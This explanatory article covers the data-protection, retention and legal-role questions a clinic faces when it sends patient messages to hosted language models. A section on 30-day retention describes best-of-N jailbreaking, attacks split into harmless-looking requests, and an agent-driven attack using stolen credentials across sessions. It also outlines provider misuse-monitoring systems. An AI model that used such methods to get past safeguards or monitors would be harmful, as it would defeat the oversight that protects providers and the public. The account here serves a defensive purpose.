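# Sending personal text to hosted language models: data protection, anonymisation and self-hosted alternatives

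## What does it mean to send personal text to a hosted language model?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using numerical parameters that its maker set by training it on a very large body of writing. The strongest models need banks of specialised processors, and most organisations that use one do not run it themselves. They send their text over the internet to a company that runs the model, called the provider, and get an answer back. A model used this way is a hosted model, and the organisation or researcher that sends the text is the customer. The customer's software usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), an address where a program submits text in a fixed format and collects the answer.

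Much of the text that organisations want to process this way is about people, such as patient messages or interview transcripts. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information of any kind is personal data if it is about a person whom someone has identified or could identify. This definition is broad because a text can make someone identifiable without naming them. The person the text is about is called the data subject. They often did not write the text and may not know it exists.

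### A clinic with 10,000 messages

Suppose a clinic lets its patients write in through a website. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey with case studies, describes the usual difficulty: the messages come in short, informal and full of errors, and a busy practice cannot read each one in time. This clinic has 10,000 of them. It wants a language model to mark each one urgent or not urgent, so that staff can open the urgent ones first. One of the messages (everyone in it is invented, and so is the town) runs as follows:

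> Hello, Marta Lindqvist here. I had my knee done on 3 November and since last night the calf is hot and swollen and I get out of breath on the stairs. Piotr (my husband) says it can wait till Monday but my sister Ewa had a clot at 41. I'm the organ builder in Aldermouth and supposed to be up a ladder all week, is that ok?

The name identifies Marta. Without it, most people in Aldermouth could still work out who wrote the message from the occupation and the town. A nurse would want to know the date of the operation, because a hot, swollen calf and breathlessness soon after knee surgery are warning signs of a blood clot. Some of the details that point to Marta are therefore also needed to judge whether her message is urgent.

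Marta chose to write to the clinic, but her message also contains health information about her sister Ewa, who had a clot. Ewa may never have dealt with the clinic and has no account with any provider, and nobody asked her whether her information could be sent to one. The message includes Piotr's opinion about his wife's leg too. Caut, Zenebe and colleagues (2026), in *What You Prompt Is What You Get*, warn that sending patients' names to an external model may break the rules for handling clinical data, and that even age and location are potentially identifying.

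### Judging the labels

The clinic also needs a way to tell whether the model's labels are any good. For example, a nurse has already sorted 100 messages and marked 10 as urgent. The model flags 12 messages as urgent, including 8 of the nurse's 10. Recall is the share of urgent messages that the model flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are urgent, here 8 of 12, or about 67%.

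Accuracy looks better than either. The model labelled 94 of the 100 messages correctly, but 86 of those were ordinary messages. A program that marked every message "not urgent" would be 90% accurate without finding anyone who needed help.

If the same proportions held across all 10,000 messages, the model would miss 200 urgent ones and raise 400 false alarms. A false alarm takes a nurse a minute or two, but one of the 200 missed messages could be Marta's. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) makes the general point that ranking an urgent case too low is typically worse than ranking a mild one too high, so a test should explicitly measure recall on urgent cases. The clinic can raise recall by flagging more messages, but this helps only up to a point. Flagging all of them would give 100% recall and 10% precision, and staff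 would still have to read every message.

The clinic's yes-or-no label is easy to score, but researchers also set up the task in finer ways. The few-shot study sorts inquiries into four classes by the follow-up they need. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) compares messages two at a time to judge which is more urgent, then uses the comparisons to sort the inbox.

### From the clinic's server to the model

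The clinic's software first builds a prompt, the whole text that goes to the model. It contains an instruction ("mark this message urgent or not urgent") followed by Marta's message. It may also contain a few worked examples, messages that staff have already labelled, because examples often improve the answers. If the clinic takes those examples from its real inbox, each of its 10,000 requests also contains several other patients' words. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts worked examples and attached documents as part of the query whose privacy is at stake.

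The software then attaches a key that identifies the clinic's account and sends the prompt over a connection secured with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects online banking. TLS gives the machines at each end a shared secret, which one uses to scramble the text and the other uses to unscramble it. Someone listening on the network can see where the data is going and roughly how much there is, but cannot read it.

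The provider's server, however, is one of the two ends. It holds the secret and decrypts the prompt on arrival, so encryption in transit hides Marta's message from everyone on the route but not from the provider. In *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, a guide for the European Data Protection Board's expert programme, Barberá (2025) treats interception and logging as separate risks at separate stages. Encryption addresses interception in transit. Logging of prompts and answers happens on the provider's own infrastructure and calls for other measures, such as collecting less and controlling who can open the logs.

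The provider cannot run an ordinary model on text that is still encrypted. Its software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a number, then with a long list of numbers that represents something of the token's meaning. The model repeatedly multiplies and adds these lists and its parameters to calculate the odds for the next token, which in this case should be "urgent". According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), these operations need direct access to the input values and give direct access to the output values. Doing the same arithmetic on numbers encrypted in the ordinary way would produce a meaningless result. Homomorphic encryption, a family of schemes designed to permit arithmetic on encrypted values, could in principle solve this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet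 mature enough for models at this scale.

(Turning words into numbers is not a form of secrecy, by the way. The table that maps tokens to numbers works in both directions, and whoever runs the model has the table.)

Several parties may be able to read Marta's message, although ordinarily it sits in a machine's memory for a moment and no employee looks at it. *Security Model*, a document from Cohere, which sells hosted models, lists four parties that could access the data in a conventional deployment: the firm that supplies the computers, whoever runs the software that loads the model, the model's maker, and the operator of the service. The firm that supplies the computers has the deepest access, since without special hardware protection it can read anything in the machine's memory. Other programs also process the text. Microsoft, for example, filters prompts and answers in real time to catch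 harmful content.

The answer returns to the clinic over the same encrypted connection. The provider may keep a copy of the exchange for a period that depends on the service and the contract. The model itself stores nothing from the exchange, and Marta's message does not change its parameters. Microsoft describes the models it hosts as stateless in this sense. Training a model on her message would be a separate step, possible only if the provider had kept the text.

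### An API is not a chatbot account

A receptionist in a hurry could skip the software and paste Marta's message into a chatbot in a web browser. The same model might answer, and the text would take much the same route, but different terms would apply. According to the March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train its models on what people type into ChatGPT and its other services for individuals, unless they opt out. It does not train on what businesses send through the API unless they opt in. ChatGPT for Healthcare is also a chatbot, but OpenAI's help pages treat it as a business product.

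The kind of account matters more than whether the text comes from a program or a keyboard, and an API can have terms that make it unsuitable for patient messages. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), Google uses what customers submit on the API's free allowance to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. Customers must not submit sensitive or personal information on the free allowance. On the paid service, Google does not use prompts to improve its products. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the paid service's data terms even when they pay nothing. Two clinics running identical code could therefore have quite different protection, depending on their country and whether they use the paid service.

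Google also forbids customers to use this API in clinical practice, a restriction that a clinic would miss if it checked only the privacy clauses. On a plain reading, this rules out the clinic's project however well it protects the text. These terms do not govern Google's separate cloud platform.

### Four arrangements

The clinic can get its 10,000 labels in four ways, which differ in who runs the model and therefore who holds the text during processing.

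| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who holds the text, besides the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own API | The company that made the model | That company, and possibly a cloud firm whose machines it rents |
| The same model through a cloud reseller | Usually the reseller, sometimes still the maker | Whichever of them runs it |
| An open-weight model rented from a host | The host | The host, and any intermediary that passes requests on |
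| An open-weight model on the clinic's own machines | The clinic | Nobody |

In the simplest case, the clinic buys access directly from the model's maker, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and that company receives Marta's message.

Buying through a cloud reseller is harder to define because the phrase covers products that work differently. On Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud company AWS, AWS runs the models and their makers do not receive the text. According to AWS's *Data retention*, this applies even to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which Anthropic makes human review a condition of access, because AWS keeps the text and may review it itself. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the newly released Fable 5 on Bedrock only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to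 Anthropic. AWS now calls that setting a legacy one and shares nothing under it, so a clinic that checked the terms in June would have had to check them again before the end of the year.

AWS customers can also buy the same models through a second service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic, rather than AWS, runs this service and processes the text, while AWS handles logins and billing. Anthropic directs customers to Bedrock if they need AWS to be the only company processing their data.

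Microsoft's catalogue, Foundry, has the same split. If the clinic picks an OpenAI model there, Microsoft hosts it and OpenAI cannot see the prompts. If the clinic picks a Claude model, Anthropic operates the service. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* states that this is so even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines. Anthropic can then review content that its safety systems flag. Knowing that the clinic uses Microsoft or AWS is therefore not enough to tell which company has Marta's message.

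When a user rents an open-weight model from a separate host, the company that trained it does not receive the text. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. (It need not be open source, a stricter label which, as Barberá notes, depends on a licence to use, study, modify and distribute the model for any purpose.) The host can load the parameters onto its own machines and sell access through an API.

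DeepInfra's *Data privacy during Inference* describes how one hosting company handles customers' text. DeepInfra normally keeps the text in memory only while the model is running, then deletes it. But it may store bulk jobs on disk for a time in encrypted form, and a customer with 10,000 messages to label would probably submit them in bulk. The company also reserves the right to look at and log a small portion of requests for debugging or security. Besides open models, it sells access to Google's and Anthropic's models, and it forwards text meant for those to the company concerned.

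Some customers reach hosts through an intermediary. Hugging Face, best known for its library of downloadable models, runs a service that routes each request to one of several hosts. In *Security & Compliance*, Hugging Face promises not to store the requests or responses it routes, and refers customers to each host's own policy for how that host handles them. The clinic would then need to check the practices of both Hugging Face and the host.

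The last arrangement is self-hosting, in which the clinic downloads an open-weight model and runs it on machines it controls, so Marta's message need not leave the building. An organisation can easily mistake another arrangement for this one. Ganesh and colleagues describe a firm whose in-house assistant runs on the firm's own infrastructure but calls another company's model through an API. They count the infrastructure as part of the trusted environment but not the model. The same applies to a triage program on the clinic's own server if it sends each message to a provider for the answer. Renting the server from a cloud company is a less clear case, because the clinic runs the model but somebody else owns the memory it runs in.

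At least one example of self-hosting is close to the clinic's own problem. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, a small model on an institution's own premises wrote artificial patient messages, which were used to train a second model to triage and route messages. No real patient's text had to leave the institution, and the trained model clearly outperformed one that relied on prompts alone. The test messages were also artificial, so it is unclear how well the trained model would sort real messages like Marta's.

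## What does the provider keep, and who can read it?

Unless the clinic runs the model on its own machines, at least one other company receives Marta's message. Several separate policies determine whether that company still has it a week later, and people often mistake an assurance about one for an assurance about all of them.

The provider may train future models on the text. It may log prompts and answers for some weeks to detect misuse, such as writing malware. It may also store text that a feature needs, such as a file a customer uploads for later use. Its employees may read some of what it stores, usually after software has flagged it. A provider can keep a promise never to train on Marta's message while storing the message for a month and letting an employee read it.

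### OpenAI's API as an example

According to the 6 November 2026 version of OpenAI's API documentation, the company has not trained on text from the API since March 2023 unless the customer has opted in.

By default, OpenAI logs all use of the API to detect misuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. The logs can contain full prompts and answers, along with the output of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it, for example under a court order, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

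What OpenAI stores to support the API's features depends on the endpoint, the address within the API to which the clinic's software sends a request. At the chat completions endpoint, OpenAI ordinarily stores no text beyond the misuse log. At the responses endpoint, which can do the same job, it also stores the response data for at least 30 days unless the software sets the "store" option to false. Files, batches (bulk jobs) and saved conversations stay until the customer deletes them. A programmer who picks an endpoint for convenience may not realise that the choice also affects how many copies of Marta's message are kept.

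A customer that wants OpenAI to store less must apply for one of two settings, and OpenAI must approve it. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps the customer's text out of the misuse logs but does not change what is stored for features. Zero data retention (ZDR) also keeps text out of those logs, and it forces the store option to false, whatever the software requests. Under either setting, the customer is responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. The clinic can apply the settings to its whole account or to single projects, and can switch them off for a project, so a colleague who starts a new project should check its setting.

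OpenAI can keep some data even under ZDR. It scans images and files for child sexual abuse material and keeps any image that its classifier flags for human review. The clinic's messages are plain text, but if the clinic began to accept photographs, a parent's picture of a child's rash could conceivably trigger the classifier. OpenAI may also keep an encrypted copy of the numbers that the model calculated from a prompt for up to 24 hours, on the machine that processed the prompt, to save computing time.

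Under the broadest exception, OpenAI may withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model after written notice. It may then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs that staff do not read unless the law requires it. To investigate or prevent a severe risk, it may instead keep the text that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

### Copies that zero data retention leaves behind

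Suppose OpenAI approves the clinic for ZDR. The clinic can wait a few hours for its 10,000 labels, so a programmer submits the messages as a bulk job. She uploads them all in one file, and OpenAI's system writes the labels to another. Files and batches aren't eligible for ZDR, so OpenAI still keeps the uploaded file, including Marta's message, until someone deletes it or it reaches any expiry date the programmer set.

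The same mistake is possible with Anthropic's bulk jobs and file uploads. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company keeps bulk jobs for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them. Its API still lets customers with ZDR use these features, because Anthropic treats using them as a choice to step outside the arrangement.

Anthropic also offers a separate arrangement for organisations under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law on health information. It relies on encryption, access controls and audit logs rather than immediate deletion. Under this arrangement, the API rejects bulk jobs with an error message, so an American clinic that submitted one by mistake would find out at once. Under the zero-data-retention arrangement, the clinic might never notice the mistake.

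The clinic can avoid the problem by sending the messages one at a time to an eligible endpoint. A program can make 10,000 separate requests without much difficulty.

A customer can connect a model to other companies' services, for example through the common standard Model Context Protocol (MCP), and those services may keep their own copies of the text. According to OpenAI's documentation, whatever reaches them falls under their own retention policies. Web search is the tool a clinic would be most likely to switch on without much thought. If the model looked up blood clots after knee surgery and put "organ builder Aldermouth" into the query, part of Marta's message would go to the search service. OpenAI excludes live web search from its contracts for American health data, although it can include an offline mode that uses stored pages. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform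 and zero data retention*, when a customer lets the model use Google Search, Google stores queries derived from the prompts for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. The customer cannot turn this storage off.

Anthropic may keep an exchange for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag it, even under a ZDR arrangement. It also keeps the safety classifiers' results for ZDR customers. These systems screen for words that a patient might use when writing to a clinic about an overdose or about hurting someone, so medical customers have more reason than most to ask how often exchanges are flagged and kept.

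### Where the text is stored

Some customers also need their text to stay in a particular country or region. Providers call this option data residency, but a provider that offers to store text in a region may still process it elsewhere.

OpenAI lets customers choose among ten regions for storage, but commits to running the model within the chosen region in only three: the United States, Europe (the European Economic Area and Switzerland) and the United Arab Emirates. If a clinic in Britain chooses the United Kingdom, OpenAI stores its text there but may process and temporarily hold it elsewhere. Regions outside the United States require approval for ZDR or a related setting, and newer models cost 10% more with data residency. Account details, usage statistics and billing information can still leave the region.

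Another company may handle the text before it reaches the provider. For its American and European addresses, OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt incoming traffic within the region, so the clinic's encrypted connection ends at Cloudflare's machines.

On Amazon's Bedrock, a customer can let requests run in whichever region has free capacity. If AWS then retains any text, it stores that text in the region that processed the request, which may not be the customer's usual region.

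### Other providers' terms

A clinic using Anthropic's models should plan on 30 days of storage unless its contract grants zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic's documentation describes prompts and answers as "not retained by default", except for its most capable models, but customers have to request ZDR, and the company's settings page labels 30-day storage as "standard". For the most capable models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allows a small group of approved reviewers to read text after an automated flag.

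Google's paid Gemini API has two sets of logs. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google keeps prompts, accompanying context and answers for 55 days to detect misuse, and authorised employees may look at what its systems flag. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes separate logs for the customer's own use. These are on by default for some calls and, since 26 October 2026, for the API's main text-generating calls in newly created projects. The project owner can turn them off.

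Human reviewers may read what customers send through Google's unpaid service. According to its 2024 terms, Google first disconnects the text from the customer's account. This would hide which clinic sent Marta's message but would leave her name in the text.

| Service | Date of terms | What the company keeps | Who may read it | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, API | November 2026 | 30 days for the most capable models; assume the same for others without ZDR | Approved reviewers, after a flag | Request ZDR, which normally excludes the most capable models |
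| Google, Gemini API, unpaid | May 2024; unchanged on these points in 2026 | Text for improving its products | Human reviewers | Use the paid service |
| Google, Gemini API, paid | February 2026 | Prompts and answers for 55 days | Authorised employees, after a flag | Turn off the separate customer logs |
| Microsoft, Foundry (models it hosts) | May 2026 | Text that features such as bulk jobs need; text for misuse checks | Microsoft staff, for misuse checks | Apply for modified monitoring |
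| AWS, Bedrock | June 2026 | Depends on the model | AWS; by default not the model's maker | Set retention to "none" |

Microsoft offers modified monitoring only to what it calls managed customers, who must apply. Microsoft warned in 2025 that it may detect misuse less accurately when nobody reviews the text.

### The dispute over 30-day retention

Until June 2026, a customer with ZDR could generally expect it to cover a provider's newest models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to approved partners, and required 30 days' retention for both. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, this requirement applies on every platform that offers these models, including the cloud resellers. Anthropic extended it to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and to the 5.2 versions on 9 November.

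Under the rule, an organisation with ZDR that called Fable 5 got an error until it turned on retention for a workspace, a subdivision of its account. Anthropic applies that change only to later requests in that workspace. The rule did not expose text already sent under ZDR, and older Claude models kept their existing terms.

Customers of the cloud resellers had more trouble finding out who would hold their text, and could get the wrong answer by reading only one company's page. In July Anthropic stated that retained data stayed with Amazon or Google when customers used those companies' platforms. But in its June documentation, AWS required customers to share their text with Anthropic to use Fable 5 on Bedrock, and Google Cloud set the same condition for its customers in July.

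Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect the series. If each variation had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 would succeed is about 95%.

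Attackers can also split a task into harmless-looking parts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation on its own could come from a conscientious security engineer.

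Stolen accounts pose a related problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports cases in which attackers used business customers' stolen credentials. Such misuse is hard to spot without a record of normal traffic. If someone stole the clinic's key and used it for hacking, their requests would stand out against thousands of triage requests. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the need to monitor activity over longer periods because they can go wrong over many steps. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

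In an August risk report that Axios quotes, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. This is some evidence that the company believed its own argument. The examples make a good case for examining requests together over time, but a weaker one that the provider has to hold the text or that its own staff must be able to read it.

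Customers objected on several grounds, including distrust of the providers. Forlini (2026), in *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, quotes an adviser to businesses who saw an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule. Some executives feared that providers would learn their trade secrets and use them to help competitors or become competitors themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that they do not train on business customers' data, but security experts told Forlini that a provider might learn from how customers work without training on their text. In July Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned companies that they were revealing proprietary knowledge to the AI laboratories. Microsoft sells its own AI services, so he has a commercial interest in the matter.

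Other objections, which Anthropic lists in its own account of its talks with customers, would hold even if every provider were honest. A business that lets a new company store its clients' data may have to notify those clients, change its contracts and extend its security audits. Many businesses also work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or drug safety reports. They have trained and cleared their own staff to read it, but not Anthropic's reviewers, however careful those reviewers are. A thief could also steal a stored copy, or a court could demand it.

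According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storage would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules. This overstates the law, since the GDPR regulates storage but does not prohibit it outright. Some American healthcare providers could also use the models from June, when Anthropic gave organisations with a HIPAA contract access through its HIPAA-ready API, with 30 days' retention.

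### Monitoring text that the customer holds

On 19 August, OpenAI offered a compromise between the two positions. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it accepts that safety systems need to look across requests, but proposes to do this without giving its staff the text. Its system, Private Safety Processing, stores a zero-data-retention customer's prompts and answers on infrastructure that the customer controls. Automated software examines related exchanges together. If it finds a pattern of misuse, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. OpenAI can act on this information, for example by restricting the account. A customer who thinks the alert is mistaken can check its own records and decide whether to show OpenAI any text. OpenAI also described a version, then in development, that would store the text on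 its own machines, encrypted with keys held by the customer.

Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after consulting more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the monitored text in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and choose fully automated review. Software then examines a rolling window of traffic for signs such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's staff and, according to Pogorelec, contain neither prompts nor answers. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer's cloud company charges for storing and moving the data.

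The two companies had therefore come close to agreement within three months. In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), had described their difference as one of custody, with Anthropic wanting enough text to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards moved Anthropic closer to OpenAI's position.

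With either system, though, a small clinic would have to set up, secure and pay for a new store of patients' messages. Under ordinary ZDR, nobody has to keep the prompts after the model has answered, but these systems need a record because software cannot detect a pattern over weeks without one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that the customer also has to find staff to deal with the alerts. A bank has a security department for this, but a clinic may have only one part-time IT worker.

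Neither system had replaced the older arrangements by the end of November. OpenAI had planned to begin its rollout in September. Its documentation of 6 November lists Private Safety Processing as a setting for ZDR customers who meet extra technical requirements, but does not show how many customers use it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on 24 November that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards had entered public beta, an open trial before full release. Eligible organisations could use it directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's and Google's clouds, while support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. Amazon runs the monitoring on Bedrock, and Google runs it on the version that Google manages.

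In the meantime, Anthropic has offered eligible customers temporary ZDR on the Fable models for their own internal business applications. It can change or withdraw the offer. The default is still 30 days' retention for every customer without such an exception, although CX Today reported in a headline that Anthropic had dropped its retention requirement.

The clinic may be able to avoid the 30-day rule by using an older Claude model with ZDR. Anthropic applies the rule only to models with unusually strong abilities in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and the clinic probably does not need one to mark messages urgent or not urgent. But Anthropic intends to apply the rule to future models of similar capability, so the clinic would need to check the terms each time it changes models.

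### What a customer can check

A customer can test some of these promises itself. The clinic can set Bedrock's retention to "none", call a model that requires retention and see whether AWS refuses the request. It can also lock that setting so no employee can change it. It can check OpenAI for files it forgot to delete.

Such tests are less useful for finding out what the provider holds. AWS warns that for some models, setting "store" to false only prevents the customer from retrieving the text, and AWS may still keep a copy for safety review. If the clinic searched for Marta's message and found nothing, the provider could still have a copy.

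The clinic must therefore rely on contracts and audits for most of the important promises. It cannot see which data OpenAI chooses for training or whether OpenAI deletes a log on the thirtieth day. Anthropic records each time a reviewer opens retained text, but it keeps that log itself, though it describes the log as tamper-proof. Eligible customers can ask for access logs of their own. An outside auditor can examine the procedures and a sample of the records, and a contract lets the clinic claim damages if the provider breaks it. Both are worth having, although damages would not make Marta's message private again.

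If the monitored text is stored in the clinic's own cloud account, the clinic can log each time the provider's software reads it and can revoke the encryption key. Gogia considered the design of OpenAI's system entirely feasible but thought it would be hard to verify. From this log, the clinic could tell that the software had read Marta's message, but not what the software did with it afterwards. The log would also not cover the model's own processing of the message, which takes place in readable form on the provider's machines.

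## Who is responsible for the text under data-protection law?

The GDPR gives most of its duties to the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor is a separate company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. If the clinic is in an EU country, it is the controller because it decided to sort its patients' messages and to use a language model to do so. It remains the controller after sending Marta's message to a provider.

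The provider is the clinic's processor only while it acts on the clinic's instructions. *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), a report by Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, explains how to determine a company's role. IMY wrote it in June after a three-month pilot with Eggsplain, which supplies servers and AI applications. IMY looks at what a company does with the data, whatever role the contract gives the company. It asks who sets the purpose and who decides the "essential means", such as which kinds of data to use, whose data, and how long to store it. A processor may still choose practical matters such as hardware, software and some security measures. IMY assesses each use of the data separately, so one company can be a processor for one use and a controller for another.

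This test is easy to apply to the clinic's basic arrangement. The clinic chooses the messages and the question and decides what staff do with the labels, while the provider runs the model and returns the answers.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) thinks the developer of a closed model and its customer are likely to be joint controllers, who decide the purposes and means of processing together and must agree who is responsible for what. In its consultation paper *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the ICO points out that the developer makes many important decisions, such as what to train the model on, before any customer uses it, and that the customer may be unable to understand or change those decisions. It advises customers to get enough information from the developer to make their own decisions, or else to recognise that the developer controls part of the processing.

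The clinic's inability to inspect how a provider trained its model is a weak reason to conclude that the provider shares in the decision to sort Marta's message. The training text affects how well the model recognises the signs of a blood clot, but the clinic alone decides which messages to send and why. The ICO described its view as "emerging thinking", and one of its examples allows either answer. When a developer tunes a model for a customer and runs it in the developer's cloud, the ICO would treat the developer as a processor if the customer has meaningful influence over the main decisions, and as a joint controller otherwise.

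### When the provider has purposes of its own

If a provider uses Marta's message to improve a model that it sells to everyone, it is acting for its own purpose and is a controller for that use. Logs kept to detect misuse are harder to classify. A provider that keeps her message for 30 days, and lets a reviewer read it if an automated system flags it, does so for purposes the clinic did not choose.

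IMY does not discuss misuse detection. Its nearest example is a supplier that analyses its customers' old support tickets to improve its own helpdesk. IMY would normally consider the supplier the controller, because it decides whether to do this, which tickets to use and how. Barberá similarly counts a hosted-model provider as a controller when it retains data for monitoring that goes beyond the customer's instructions. The storage period also suggests that Anthropic is a controller, because IMY treats the period as an essential means, and Anthropic, rather than its customers, set the 30-day rule for its most capable models.

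A provider could argue that misuse checks are a security measure, which a processor is free to choose. This is convincing when the checks protect the clinic, for example by revealing that someone has stolen its API key. It is less convincing when the provider is looking for customers who want help with a cyberattack, because that search benefits other people rather than the clinic.

The classification matters because a controller needs its own legal basis and, for health data, must also meet one of the extra conditions in Article 9 of the GDPR. The condition that lets a clinic use health data to provide care does not obviously cover a software company's search for hackers. Companies can often process ordinary personal data on the basis of legitimate interest, but Article 9 has no such condition. It may therefore be hard for a provider to justify keeping patients' messages for its own checks,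 and for the clinic to justify sharing them for that purpose. This gives the clinic a legal reason to ask for zero data retention, although the exceptions to that arrangement raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

| Use of Marta's message | The clinic's role | The provider's role |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's model labels it | Controller | Processor |
| The provider stores it in a bulk file for the clinic | Controller | Processor |
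| The provider keeps it to detect misuse by customers | Controller for the decision to send it | Probably a controller |
| The provider trains a general model on it | Controller for the decision to send it | Controller |
| The clinic's own machines label it | Controller | None |

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, has had to assign these roles for its own use of GPT@EC, a European Commission service that gives its staff a choice of language models. EU institutions have their own data protection regulation, which uses the same roles as the GDPR. The EDPS is the controller for what its staff type and for how they use the answers. The Commission's IT department is a processor when it provides the service, and a separate controller when it keeps security logs, bills for use and monitors safety. Microsoft, Amazon and the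 French company Mistral are processors.

GPT@EC avoids the hard case because the cloud companies do not monitor it for misuse. Instead, a scanner on the Commission's own premises examines every prompt and answer. The cloud companies do not store the text, and their contracts restrict them from viewing it. The Commission keeps an audit log for a year, which includes prompts and answers in an encrypted form that even its system administrators cannot read. The Commission is a public body and accepts the duties of a controller for this monitoring and record-keeping. A small clinic would have trouble getting similar terms, since Microsoft offers modified monitoring only to its managed customers.

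### The clinic's duties

IMY's report covers only the roles. The legal site datenrecht.ch notes that the report omits the legal basis for processing and data subjects' rights. The clinic has to work through both before it sends anything.

The clinic first needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. A public clinic would usually rely on its public task, and a private one on its contract with the patient or its legitimate interests. Consent is a poor choice because Marta could agree to the use of her own information but not of Ewa's or Piotr's, and the clinic would need another way to sort the messages of patients who refused.

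The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) describes a three-step test for legitimate interests. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. The rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the interest, which depends partly on what they could reasonably expect. The clinic could have difficulty with the necessity step, because sending the messages to another company is hardly necessary if a model on the clinic's own server would sort them equally well.

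Processing health data also requires an Article 9 condition. The obvious one covers the provision of health care, provided that someone bound by professional secrecy is responsible for the processing. It can also cover the information about Ewa's clot, since a nurse needs Marta's family history to judge her risk. National law may add requirements. German criminal law, for instance, punishes doctors who reveal patients' secrets, and lets them involve outside service providers only as far as the work requires and under a duty of secrecy. A company sending ordinary support tickets needs a condition for health data only if a ticket contains some, such as when a customer explains that she is returning a product because she has cancer.

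Under the principle of data minimisation, the clinic must then limit the text to what the task requires. The model needs the date of Marta's operation, but it doesn't need her name, because the clinic can attach a random number to each message and use it to match the label to the patient afterwards. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of a training course on AI and data protection, recommends removing or obscuring names, addresses and financial details before any text reaches the model. The principle also applies to the worked examples in the prompt, where the clinic can often use invented messages instead of real ones.

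Patients have a right to know how the clinic uses their messages, even when it does not need their consent. The EDPS's notice about GPT@EC is a useful model. It names the controller and each processor, and explains the purposes, the legal basis, the storage periods, how to complain, and people's rights, such as the right to a copy of their data. It also commits to answering requests within one month, or up to three for complicated ones. The clinic should update its own notice before it processes the messages. Writing to Ewa and everyone else whom patients mention would take more work, but the GDPR makes exceptions for disproportionate effort and for information covered by professional secrecy.

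The notice should also explain how much the label affects a patient's care. The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and the EDPS forbids its staff to use GPT@EC for such decisions. If nurses read the messages labelled urgent first and the rest later the same day, the label changes only the order in which they read them. But if nobody reads the rest, a wrong label could leave Marta without care through a decision that no person made.

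Under Article 28, the processor contract must bind the provider to the clinic's documented instructions, confidentiality and suitable security. The provider must also help the clinic answer patients' requests, submit to audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If the provider suffers a breach, it must tell the clinic without undue delay. The clinic normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

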